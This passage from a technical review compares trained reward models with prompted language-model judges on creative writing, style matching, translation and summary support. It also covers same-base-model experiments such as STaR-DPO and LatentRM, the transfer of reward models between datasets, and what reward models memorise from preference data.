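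Written reasoning lowered accuracy here, whereas Ying and colleagues concluded the opposite. A generative model trained to write an explanation before choosing scored 72%. However, its training explanations came from GPT-4.1, which is less accurate than the trained models. The model may have learned some of GPT-4.1's mistakes, in which case the result reflects the quality of those explanations more than the effect of reasoning in general.

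#### What upvotes measure

A story can collect upvotes because it is good, but also because it was posted early, is long or has a well-known author. Fein and colleagues tried to remove some of these influences. They paired stories only if the one with more votes had been posted later, so that extra time online could not explain its lead, and they required a vote gap of at least 25%. The story with more votes was longer in 65% of the resulting pairs, so they removed pairs until it was equally likely to be longer or shorter.

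The cleaning mattered, since 1-billion-parameter models trained on far larger but less carefully filtered sets levelled off at 65% to 70% accuracy. Without the length correction, the reward model also preferred the longer story in most cases. A reward model trained on raw upvotes therefore learns a good deal about exposure and length.

The rest seems to be partly literary quality and partly the forum's taste, which a literary magazine might well not share. Fein and colleagues trained a simple linear model on interpretable features, and it predicted the winner 61.2% of the time. Winning stories tended to show a character's inner thoughts, comment on their own storytelling, or have witty and darkly humorous dialogue. Long passages of world-building counted against a story. The researchers also read 50 pairs and noticed many twists and punchlines among the winners.

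For each model family, Fein and colleagues tried six judge prompts on 500 training pairs and kept the most accurate. Three of the six prompts had the judge predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and two of those described what Reddit readers tend to like. The five-point deficit is therefore probably not due only to judges applying a more conventional idea of good writing.

#### Testing the Reddit model elsewhere

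Fein and colleagues also tested whether their scalar model could judge AI-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and crowd workers compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest. They preferred the highest-scoring story 56.4% of the time. That is a weak result for the two extremes of 64 stories, although the stories may have been too similar for people to have a clear preference. According to the 2025 preprint of *LitBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance in the same study.

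The reward model did even worse on five writing benchmarks made by other researchers, which mostly compare edited drafts of AI-written text:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Style-Mimic | 301 | 66.8 |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | 53.8 |
| Synthetic-Mirror | 1,122 | 50.2 |
| LAMP-Test | 1,210 | 47.8 |
| Art-or-Artifice | 144 | 47.2 |

A model that beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Reddit stories therefore performs close to chance on four of these five sets. This is one of the clearest cases of a reward model failing outside its training data, because the model and the task, picking the better piece of writing, stay the same. Fein and colleagues do not report a prompted judge's scores on these sets, so a judge might also have scored poorly.

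Xia and colleagues had similar success training on the target task. They trained their StoryReward models on about 100,000 pairs of stories. The version built on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% on StoryRMB, almost nine points above GPT-4o and 21 above its base model. The Llama 3.1 8B version gained more, rising from 24.3% to 61.4%, but still scored below GPT-4o.

Few of the StoryReward pairs record a direct human choice between two stories. About 6,000 use readership figures from the Chinese site Douban. In another 30,000, the preferred story is human-written and the other is an AI rewrite deliberately made worse, for instance by changing the ending. About 10,000 compare two AI continuations of a human story, where only the preferred one was written with access to the real ending. A language model chose the preferred story in the rest, which make up more than half the total. Since language models also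 proposed many of the test labels, some of StoryReward's lead may come from learning other language models' preferences.

### When the prompt makes the style clear

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether an evaluator can adapt to what a particular user wants, whereas most writing benchmarks assume that one text is better for everybody. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and a separate prompt to suit each one. In an item about armed robbery, a short, formal response suits a prompt asking for a precise definition for legal documents, while a long, chatty one suits a prompt asking for an explanation that will hold the attention of teenagers at a safety workshop. A reward model that always prefers the same style will get some of these prompts right and the others wrong.

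The best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was trained on a large set of preference pairs curated by people and AI together. It is level with a prompted Qwen3-235B, a model with almost 30 times as many parameters:

| | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-235B, ranking all four |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 69.97% | 69.77% |
| Best of four | 49.16% | 49.27% |
| Same ranking for three paraphrases | 57.95% | 16.34% |

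The averages hide differences between categories. The reward model is ahead by about two points on writing and three on safety, while the judge, Qwen3-235B, is ahead by almost five on reasoning. Every answer to a reasoning prompt is correct, so the judge's advantage there can't come from checking whether the solutions are right.

The gap in consistency is real, but part of it comes from the method. Zhou and Li wrote three versions of each prompt and counted an evaluator as consistent only if it ranked all four responses in the same order every time. They shuffled the responses before showing them to the judge, so a judge that is sensitive to order could change its ranking even if the new wording had no effect. Order can't affect the scalar model. A consistent evaluator can also be inaccurate. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, an implicit reward model, is slightly more consistent than the Skywork model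 but has a pairwise accuracy of only 55.38%.

#### One judge, four scores

RMGAP also shows how much a judge's accuracy depends on the way researchers extract its opinion. Zhou and Li tested two small models using four methods:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering "YES" when asked if the response is good | 66.81 | 67.13 |
| Probability that the model would write the response itself | 61.30 | 59.89 |
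| Ranking all four responses | 58.23 | 57.84 |
| Rating each response from 1 to 10 | 43.77 | 44.95 |

The same model gains 23 points when researchers read its probabilities instead of asking it for a rating. VQAScore takes a similar approach to images and got much better results from Qwen2.5-VL-7B than a written comparison did.

Part of this gap comes from how ties are scored. A response counts as the winner only if its score is strictly higher, so every tie counts as a mistake, and a judge that rates with whole numbers from 1 to 10 will often give two responses the same score. If a quarter of Qwen2.5-7B's comparisons were ties, for example, giving half credit for them would raise its accuracy from about 44% to 56%, which is better than guessing but still well below the best method.

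The method used to get scores from a prompted judge can change a study's conclusion. Skywork's reward model, which was built from Qwen3-8B, leads that model by 25 points when Qwen3-8B gives ratings, but by less than three when researchers use its probability of "YES". Researchers who tried only ratings would conclude that preference training had greatly improved the model.

Language models wrote the responses and prompts behind these figures, and other language models checked that they matched. People inspected 20% of the items, but none of the figures measures agreement with people. DeepSeek-V3.2 was one of the checkers and also one of the judges tested. RMGAP is best seen as a test of following instructions about style, which may be easier to learn from general preference data than literary taste. Not every reward model learned it, however. RM-Mistral-7B, the best scalar model on English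 creative writing, scored 50.01%. It was within about a point of 50% in all four domains, so the run may have been faulty.

### Translation

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested prompted judges and general reward models on pairs of translations that people had rated from 1 to 6. In the harder half of the test, the two translations in each pair have similar ratings. Gehrmann later ran the same hard pairs through CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters that was trained on human ratings of translations.

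| Evaluator | Type | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 | 72.3 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | Prompted judge | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 | 71.5 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | General reward model | 59 | 61 | 74 | 82 | 69.0 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | General reward model | 67 | 60 | 72 | 74 | 68.3 |
| CometKiwi | Translation metric | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 | 68.0 |
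| Gemma 2 9B | Prompted judge | 57.5 | 66 | 52 | 85 | 65.1 |

Gehrmann emphasises that CometKiwi, a small, old metric, beats GPT-4o on translations into Chinese by 86% to 80%. Each direction has only 100 hard pairs, so a six-point difference could easily be chance. Gehrmann compared CometKiwi with only the two best judges overall, but Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B came closer, both scoring 85% into Chinese. CometKiwi lost to GPT-4o by 18 points on translations from Chinese into English, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

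CometKiwi can stand in for a reward model because it gives each translation a single score. But it was trained only on translation ratings and would be useless for choosing between two chat answers. Its results show what a small specialised evaluator can do, but they are weak evidence of how well general preference training carries over to translation. Eurus and URM are a better test of that. They are three or four points behind GPT-4o on average, which is within the margin of error for 400 pairs. General reward models therefore seem to handle translation reasonably well, even though their training data is mostly English.

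Trained reward models are less dependable when the whole conversation is in a language other than English. Gureja and colleagues translated the general benchmark RewardBench into 23 languages. Compared with English, prompted judges lost 3% on average, while scalar and implicit reward models lost more than 8%. URM, a reward model, and Gemma 2 9B, a prompted judge, are similar in size and average 76.2% and 76.6% across the languages. But URM's accuracy ranges from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish, whereas Gemma's stays between 74.3% and 77.8%. This looks like a gap in the languages covered by URM's reward training data, although the two have different base models, and URM's, Llama 3.1, may simply be worse at Hebrew.

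### Summaries

A summary can read well and still contain claims that the original article doesn't support. SEAHORSE, a collection of over 100,000 human judgements of summaries in several languages, includes yes-or-no labels for whether the article supports each summary. Gehrmann gave prompted judges the annotators' instructions and compared them with a metric that SEAHORSE's creators had fine-tuned on its data. The metric's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.59. The best judge reached 0.50, even though the judges included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with large reasoning budgets.

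The comparison may not be quite fair. Gehrmann could use only 7,793 of the 18,330 test examples because some of the source articles were unavailable. The metric's score of 0.59 seems to be the one its creators published, which would cover the full test set. If the missing examples were easier, the real gap is smaller.

The two reasoning models gave the same answer on 89% of the summaries, while human annotators agreed with one another on only 73%. The best judge matched the human labels about 74% of the time, roughly as often as the annotators agreed among themselves. The judges may be applying a consistent standard of support that differs from the annotators', while the fine-tuned metric may have learned the annotators' habits along with the task. Gehrmann likewise suggests that quirks in the annotation could be lowering the judges' scores, and concludes that it remains unclear whether they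 have caught up with dedicated models.

As with CometKiwi, the best performer is a specialised metric. It was trained on yes-or-no labels for a single question, and training on overall preference would not specifically train a general reward model to check whether each claim appears in the source.

### The text results together

Evaluators trained on the task itself usually beat the prompted judge, except mainly in Chinese-to-English translation. General reward models beat the judge in some comparisons and lose in others. Margins are in percentage points unless marked otherwise, and the year is when the judge was released.

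| Task | Trained evaluator | Trained on | Prompted judge | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English creative writing | RM-Mistral-7B | General preferences | Doubao-1.5-Pro (2025) | Judge | 6.1 |
| English creative writing | RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | General preferences | Doubao-1.5-Pro (2025) | Reward model | 13.1 |
| Best of four stories | ArmoRM | General preferences | GPT-4o (2024) | Judge | 16.6 |
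| Best of four stories | StoryReward-Qwen | Story pairs | GPT-4o (2024) | Reward model | 8.7 |
| Reddit stories | Scalar model on Llama 8B | Older stories from the same forum | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Reward model | About 5 |
| Matching a requested style | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | General preferences | Qwen3-235B (2025) | Tie | 0.2 |
| Hard translation pairs, all directions | Eurus-RM-7B | General preferences | GPT-4o (2024) | Judge, within the margin of error | 3.3 |
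| English to Chinese | CometKiwi | Translation ratings | GPT-4o (2024) | Metric, within the margin of error | 6 |
| Chinese to English | CometKiwi | Translation ratings | GPT-4o (2024) | Judge | 18 |
| Whether a summary is supported | Fine-tuned SEAHORSE metric | Labels from the same collection | Best of several, including GPT-5 (2025) | Metric | 0.09 in correlation |

All these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have released much stronger general models since. A current judge might well score higher than the trained model on Reddit stories, where the trained model leads by only five points. But stronger models don't necessarily match people's preferences better, as GPT-5.2's near-chance score on creative writing shows. Several of the reward models, including ArmoRM and Eurus, are just as old as the judges, so newer ones might also narrow the judges' leads.

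## Experiments that hold the base model or the training data fixed

Researchers can separate the effect of preference training from differences in capability by building the reward model and the prompted judge from the same base model. If the reward model still performs worse, the base model had enough ability for the task and something about the reward model kept it from using that ability. In same-base comparisons on images, the trained evaluator mostly performed better, but the prompted base model was a weak judge.

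Even when a reward model and a prompted judge share a base model, they usually differ in whether they see the outputs together and whether they reason in writing. The most informative experiments therefore include intermediate evaluators, such as a trained model that reads both outputs together but writes no reasoning.

All the experiments below use small base models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so they can't show how much a frontier model would gain or lose from the same training. Each covers only a few training sets and tests on a mixture of chat, mathematics, code and safety questions instead of a single generation task such as writing stories. Many test pairs contrast a correct answer with an incorrect one, which suits a judge that can solve the problem itself.

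### One base model and two training sets

Mahan and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in October 2024, building every evaluator from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one group on the broad UltraFeedback dataset and another on UltraInteract, a set of multi-step mathematics, code and logic problems, some of which involve tools. Each group included a Bradley–Terry scalar model, a generative model that outputs only its verdict, and a generative model called STaR-DPO that reasons first. The prompted judges had no preference training, so "after" in the table applies only to the trained models. All figures are percentages.

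| Evaluator | UltraFeedback test | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract test | RewardBench reasoning, after UltraInteract | Rest of RewardBench, after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, verdict only | 52.25 | 60.6 | – | – | – |
| Prompted judge, with reasoning | 67.75 | 75.2 or 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Bradley–Terry scalar model | 73–74 | Below 78.9 | About 94 | Below 50 | Below 78.0 |
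| Generative model, verdict only | 73–74 | 78.9 | About 94 | 70.8 | Below 78.0 |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 | 75.0 |

Mahan and colleagues report two RewardBench scores for the reasoning judge, possibly because one comes from a single judgement and the other from a majority vote over 32 judgements.

The trained models beat the prompted judge on data like their own training data, by about six points on UltraFeedback and 25 on UltraInteract. The paper's abstract gives these gaps as 9% and 36%, which are relative differences (94 is about 36% more than 68.8). The abstract also reports that the trained reasoning judges beat Bradley–Terry models by 10% to 45% on out-of-distribution tests. If the 10% refers to RewardBench after UltraFeedback training, the Bradley–Terry model scored about 74% or 75% there, slightly below the untrained judge.

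#### After broad training

UltraFeedback training did not damage the model's judgement on other material. The clearest evidence comes from the two verdict-only evaluators, because they share a base model and an output format and differ only in training. The untrained one scored 60.6% on RewardBench and the trained one 78.9%, even though the training was not designed for that benchmark.

Letting the untrained model reason before its verdict added almost as much, between 15 and 17 points. Reasoning therefore explains why the prompted judge kept up with the trained models on RewardBench, and comparing a reasoning judge with a scalar model mixes the effects of reasoning and training.

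#### After narrow training

The results after UltraInteract training are much worse for the scalar model. It was right on about 94% of the held-out UltraInteract pairs but scored below chance on the reasoning part of RewardBench, where its base model scored 76.6% as a prompted judge. Given the base model's score, lack of ability can't explain this. A simple gap in subject matter can't explain it either, because both the training set and this part of RewardBench consist of mathematics and code.

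A score below 50% also means that the model did worse than random guessing. Some feature associated with better answers in UltraInteract must have been associated with worse ones in RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues don't identify this feature, but the two sets look quite different. UltraInteract contains steps from long problem-solving sessions, and a scalar model could easily have learned what a good step looks like in that format.

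The generative model that gives only a verdict scored 70.8%, although it had the same base model and training pairs as the scalar model and also did no reasoning. Unlike the scalar model, it reads both answers together, and it gives its verdict through the language model's existing output layer instead of a new layer learned from scratch. Either difference might matter, and the experiment doesn't separate them, but it shows that the training data was not the only reason for the scalar model's collapse.

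### Training a judge on its own reasoning

STaR-DPO held up far better. Its name comes from the Self-Taught Reasoner, an earlier method that trains a model on its own successful reasoning, and from direct preference optimisation. The training works as follows:

1. Mahan and colleagues divide the preference pairs into three equal parts. The model judges the pairs in the first part, writing out its reasoning before each verdict.
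2. They check each verdict against the label.
3. They match reasoning that led to a correct verdict with reasoning that led to a wrong one, and use DPO to make the first more likely relative to the second.
4. The updated model judges the next part, and the cycle repeats.

Nobody has to write example explanations, because the labels alone determine which reasoning counts as good. The wrong verdicts are important for training, since a version that only imitated its own successful reasoning scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, no better than the untrained judge.

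After UltraInteract training, STaR-DPO scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning part, more than ten points above the untrained judge. On the other parts it scored 75.0%, compared with 78.0% for the untrained judge, so narrow training still slightly lowered scores outside its subject.

Written reasoning is not enough to prevent the kind of failure seen in the scalar model. Mahan and colleagues trained another judge on explanations that the model wrote after being told which answer had won. The accuracies below, in percent, come from the three rounds of UltraInteract training:

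| Judge | Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-DPO | UltraInteract | 86.5 | 88.4 | 90.2 |
| STaR-DPO | RewardBench, all parts | 78.0 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| Trained on explanations of the known answer | UltraInteract | 85.1 | 88.6 | 90.8 |
| Trained on explanations of the known answer | RewardBench, all parts | 68.6 | 61.4 | 58.2 |

The two judges have almost the same accuracy on UltraInteract but differ by 21 points on RewardBench. Testing them only on held-out training data would not have revealed this gap. The second judge also became less accurate on RewardBench in every round while its in-distribution accuracy was still rising.

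Mahan and colleagues suspect that the explanations differed from what the model would write without knowing the answer, so its reasoning on new tasks no longer resembled the reasoning it was trained on. A simpler explanation may be the learning rate, which was 20 times higher than STaR-DPO's and could have moved this judge much further from the base model. However, training on another model's explanations did hurt judges elsewhere. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's explanations scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback, below the untrained model, and GPT-4.1's explanations similarly hurt the Reddit story judge in *LitBench*.

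STaR-DPO's results also take a lot of compute to reproduce. Each verdict is a majority vote over 32 written judgements, while a scalar model needs one pass over each answer. With a single judgement per pair, STaR-DPO's overall RewardBench score after UltraInteract training falls from 79.2% to 74.4%.

### Five evaluators from one 4-billion-parameter model

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared five evaluators built from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One was an untrained prompted judge, and the other four were trained on the same 43,201 examples. The training set was 35% general chat and 35% mathematics, and the rest was science and code, safety, and pairs designed to mislead evaluators.

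Before training, Lee and colleagues discarded the 40% of examples that small networks could most easily predict from surface features. This should have made it harder for the scalar model to rely on shortcuts. Some examples had up to eight responses, so they trained the scalar model with Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings.

| Evaluator | In-distribution rank correlation | RM-Bench (%) | PPE Correctness (%) |
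|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 0.497 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Scalar reward model | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Generative reward model | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Multitask model | 0.706 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

The rank correlation is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, 0.673 means that about 84% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.497 about 75%. The other two columns are out-of-distribution tests. RM-Bench tests whether an evaluator can detect small differences in content when the style of the answers varies, and PPE Correctness uses hard questions with checkable answers.

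The scalar model leads the prompted judge by about nine points on familiar data and trails it by one or two on the other benchmarks. Each model was trained only once, so the small deficit could disappear with a different random seed, but the loss of a nine-point lead is harder to explain by chance.

#### Mathematics and everything else

The results differ much more between subjects than the averages suggest. Mathematics made up over a third of the training data, and on mathematics questions from the training distribution the scalar model had a rank correlation of 0.606, against 0.398 for the judge. But the judge did better on the mathematics questions in RM-Bench, by 85.0% to 71.1%, and in PPE Correctness, by 89.0% to 76.1%.

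This is consistent with the results of UltraInteract training. Training data can cover a subject without covering the answers an evaluator will meet in it. A judge that works through a solution can check an unfamiliar answer, while the scalar model has to rely on whatever features distinguished right answers from wrong ones in its training examples.

The scalar model did better on tasks that need less reasoning. It scored 64.1% on following instructions, against the judge's 53.2%, and also led on RM-Bench's chat and safety questions. The judge's advantage in mathematics may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it judges stories or images, which have no solution to check.

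The scalar model was more vulnerable to misleading style than the judge. On the RM-Bench pairs where style is most distracting, the scalar model scored 61.6% and the judge scored 66.7%, but the two were level on the easiest pairs.

#### How LatentRM combines reasoning with a score

LatentRM has two parts that start as copies of the same model. The first reads the prompt and all the responses, writes its own criteria, evaluates each response and gives it a mark out of ten. The second reads everything the first has written and computes a separate reward for each response from the hidden state just before the written mark.

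During training, the first part writes eight evaluations of each example, and the second part learns to rank the responses correctly using those evaluations. The first part's reward for each evaluation is the log probability that the second part assigns to the correct ranking, measured relative to the average for the eight. The first part therefore learns to write whatever most helps the second part, even if its own scores are wrong.

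The multitask model has the same two parts, but its training rewards the first for giving accurate marks. It performed almost as well as LatentRM, and with one run of each, the difference may be noise. Both beat the plain scalar model by at least six points on each out-of-distribution benchmark, so the main gain seems to come from giving a scalar model reasoning as input. Presenting the responses side by side could also account for part of it, since the plain scalar model scored each one alone. In a similar comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base, *GRAM-R²* (2025) found that a generative model trained to reason beat a plain scalar one by 10.1 points on RM-Bench.

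The ordinary generative reward model had less consistent results. Compared with the untrained judge, training raised its accuracy by 3.5 points on RM-Bench but lowered it by 3.2 points on PPE Correctness.

### Changing only the reward calculation

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, isolated a much smaller difference, which was how the model computes the reward. They trained scalar and implicit reward models from the same base models, on the same pairs and with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The scalar models compute the reward with an added output layer, while the implicit ones use the change in the answer's probability.

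The following accuracies are averages over six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. RewardMATH is a set of preference pairs for mathematics.

| Training set | Test | Scalar (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
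| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models usually do worse when the wording changes, but after UltraFeedback training they do ten points better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage.

#### Why wording matters more to implicit models

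Razin and colleagues explain the sensitivity to wording by working out how one training step affects the reward of an answer outside the training set. If the hidden states stay fixed, the change for a scalar model is:

change in r_new = η · g · h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

Here each h is the hidden state for a prompt and answer, η is the size of the training step, and g is the probability the model gave to the rejected answer. The new answer gains reward if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's than with the rejected answer's. Because hidden states largely reflect meaning, a paraphrase of the chosen answer should also gain reward, even if the two share no words.

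For an implicit model, the change also depends on the exact tokens. If the chosen answer begins with "Yes", training makes that word more likely. Since the probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, alternatives such as "Certainly" can become less likely. An answer that begins with "Certainly" may then lose reward even if it means the same thing.

A small experiment produced this effect in an extreme form. Razin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with various statements, and wrote four chosen responses agreeing and four rejected ones disagreeing. Scalar and implicit reward models both learned to rank these responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the scalar models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

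They also proved a result for a simplified case in which the hidden states are fixed and answers are one token long. When neither answer appeared in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, because training never changes the difference between the two rewards. A scalar model can still rank such answers correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones. Real answers are longer and real training changes the hidden states, so the proof identifies a tendency but doesn't predict how large the gap will be.

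#### A rejected explanation

Other researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit model built from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the scalar model, but could not generate any. An evaluator can therefore learn to judge answers to a task it can't perform, at least when the task has a simple rule.

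Razin and colleagues also tested a generative reward model, whose reward is its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. As they had predicted, it was more robust to rewording than the implicit models, because its reward depends on how the model represents the whole response rather than on how likely each word was.

The scalar models lost almost nine points on the paraphrased and translated UltraFeedback pairs. When trained on mathematics alone, they scored at chance on chat and code. But they scored 98.8% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which are part of the section on which the UltraInteract model fell below chance, so narrow training can carry over almost perfectly to a new test that closely resembles the training set.

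### Moving reward models between similar datasets

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller change than going from mathematics to chat. They moved reward models between datasets with the same broad purpose, using three sets of preferences for helpful answers and three for harmless ones. They mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. For comparison, they also trained scalar models on the original labels, and the results for those models directly measure how well preference training transfers.

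The helpfulness results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 test (%) | Anthropic Helpful test (%) | UltraFeedback test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The HelpSteer3 model's score drops by 18 points on Anthropic Helpful, partly because that test is harder. Even a model trained for it scores only 72.6%. About seven of the 18 points reflect the test's difficulty, and the rest come from training on a different dataset.

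Measured this second way, the loss averages 5.2 points across all the transfers, including those with a second set of models built from Qwen3-8B. In Le and colleagues' full results, the average is about 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The loss may be smaller for harmlessness because those datasets are more alike. Their preferred answers average 38 to 82 tokens, compared with 56 to 389 in the helpfulness sets.

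The datasets differ in more than length. Anthropic's labels are human choices between two answers, while in HelpSteer3 several annotators grade how much better one answer is, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4 ratings. HelpSteer3 also has less than a sixth as many training pairs as Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these influences, so the loss could come from unfamiliar answers, a different idea of helpfulness or too little data.

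Training on a different dataset sometimes works better than training on the target dataset. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test of harmlessness, the Llama model trained on that dataset scored 89.3%, while one trained on RAIL, a dataset less than a third of the size, scored 96.5%. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. Compared with PKU's training labels, RAIL's may be more consistent or may reflect more clearly the features that decide the PKU test.

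The choice of dataset mattered more than the quality of the labels. Replacing the original labels with those of a weaker model lowered accuracy by a further 1.15 points on average under a new dataset. Le and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.23 points with a method called ANCHOR, which penalises moving the model's hidden states too far from those of the base model. For the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. This is about the same as the accuracy with the original labels, but more than eleven points below that of a model trained on Anthropic Helpful. Preserving the base model's features seems to prevent some of the harm from poor labels, but it can't teach the model preferences that are missing from the training data.

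Le and colleagues did not test a prompted judge, but Mahan and colleagues prompted the same Llama model to judge UltraFeedback pairs, and it scored 67.75%. The two Llama reward models trained on other helpfulness datasets scored 71.5% and 73.5% on UltraFeedback. The test pairs may differ between the papers, and the labels reflect GPT-4's preferences more directly than people's. Still, switching from one general chat dataset to another does not seem enough to make a reward model less accurate than its own base model prompted as a judge.

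## Studies of what reward models pick up from preference data

The same-base experiments show that a scalar reward model can do well on familiar data and badly elsewhere, but they do not show which features the model relied on. For example, Mahan and colleagues did not identify what made their UltraInteract model score below chance. Other researchers have looked for such features directly.

### Measuring memorisation

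Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same scalar reward model many times on different parts of a dataset. They did this with two collections of conversations in which people marked the responses they preferred. PRISM has about 58,000 preference pairs from 1,396 users, who rate up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models in the first turn of each conversation. The researchers used the English-language part of Community Alignment, which has 137,000 pairs, with all responses written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

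The researchers made 25 training subsets of each dataset. Every user's pairs appear in 20 of the subsets and are missing from the other five, so for any pair there are 20 reward models that trained on it and five that didn't. The pair's counterfactual memorisation is the difference between the average probabilities that these two groups give to the user's choice:

memorisation = mean P(user's choice) with the pair in training − mean P(user's choice) with the pair held out

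Suppose a user preferred a one-word answer to a long one. If the 20 models trained on this pair give the short answer an average probability of 0.85, and the other five give it 0.30, the memorisation is the difference, 0.55. The models get this pair right only after training on it. If the user had preferred the long answer, the averages for that answer might have been 0.95 and 0.90, a difference of just 0.05. A pair with averages of 0.50 and 0.45 has the same difference, even though the models never learned it, so Verhoeven and colleagues analyse the two averages as well as the difference.

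Most pairs look like the long-answer example, with high probabilities in both groups. Strongly memorised pairs are rare.

### Predicting which pairs a model memorises

To find out what sets memorised pairs apart, Verhoeven and colleagues recorded 84 features of each response, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They added information about the users and, for PRISM, the model that wrote each response. They then trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' behaviour from the differences between the two responses. The network explained these shares of the variance on pairs that it had not trained on:

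| Predicted quantity | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the user's choice, pair in training | 56% | 63% |
| Probability of the user's choice, pair held out | 52% | 38% |
| Memorisation | 39% | 33% |

A method called SHAP then divided each prediction into contributions from the individual features. The contributions add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. A large contribution shows that the small network uses the feature, but not that the reward model does. For instance, if longer responses also tend to be more compliant, SHAP may attribute some of the effect of compliance to length. Most of the variation in memorisation also remains unexplained. The results are therefore associations, as Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge.

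#### Strong preferences

The strength of users' preference for one response was the best predictor of memorisation in Community Alignment and the second best in PRISM. In PRISM, when reward models had trained on a pair, they gave the user's choice a higher probability the further apart the two ratings were. On held-out pairs, the gap made little difference except at the extremes.

Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models memorise easy pairs unnecessarily. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the scores for such a pair move further apart, even if the model learns nothing about other pairs. They argue that an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the easy pairs and memorise the difficult exceptions.

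A simpler explanation is possible for both datasets. For PRISM, the researchers included preference strength in the training loss, following Llama 2, whose loss requires a wider score gap when the preference is stronger. The PRISM models' behaviour may result from this loss.

The Community Alignment loss has no such term, but the researchers estimated preference strength there from prompts that several users had answered, so a weak preference means that users disagreed about the same responses. If half chose A over B and half chose B over A, a reward model that can't tell the users apart must give their choices an average probability of 0.5, however much it memorises. Pairs with weak preferences would therefore look poorly memorised in any such model, which leaves little evidence that these models used their capacity badly.

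#### Generators and recruitment

In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models never saw the names of these models, but they consistently scored some models' responses higher than others'. They ranked the models much as users did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.81 to 0.85. When a response from a generally popular model lost, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on that pair.

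Some of this is probably justified, because better language models write better answers on average. But the cue is useless for choosing among outputs from one generator. Image datasets may have the same problem. The reward models also did worse when the same model had written both responses, even on pairs from their own training data.

This cue is absent from Community Alignment, where all responses come from one model. The reward models did worse on that dataset's pairs from users with no more than a secondary education, especially when those pairs were held out. Nearly all these users joined in a second recruitment round, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no clear difference between these users and the others in their English or their topics, and conclude that the reward models had memorised a trace of how the dataset was assembled.

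That conclusion is less certain than the one about generators. These users may want different things from a chatbot, in which case the problem is poor coverage of their preferences. Their choices may also be less consistent, since the reward models gave those choices lower probabilities even after training on them.

#### Length and compliance

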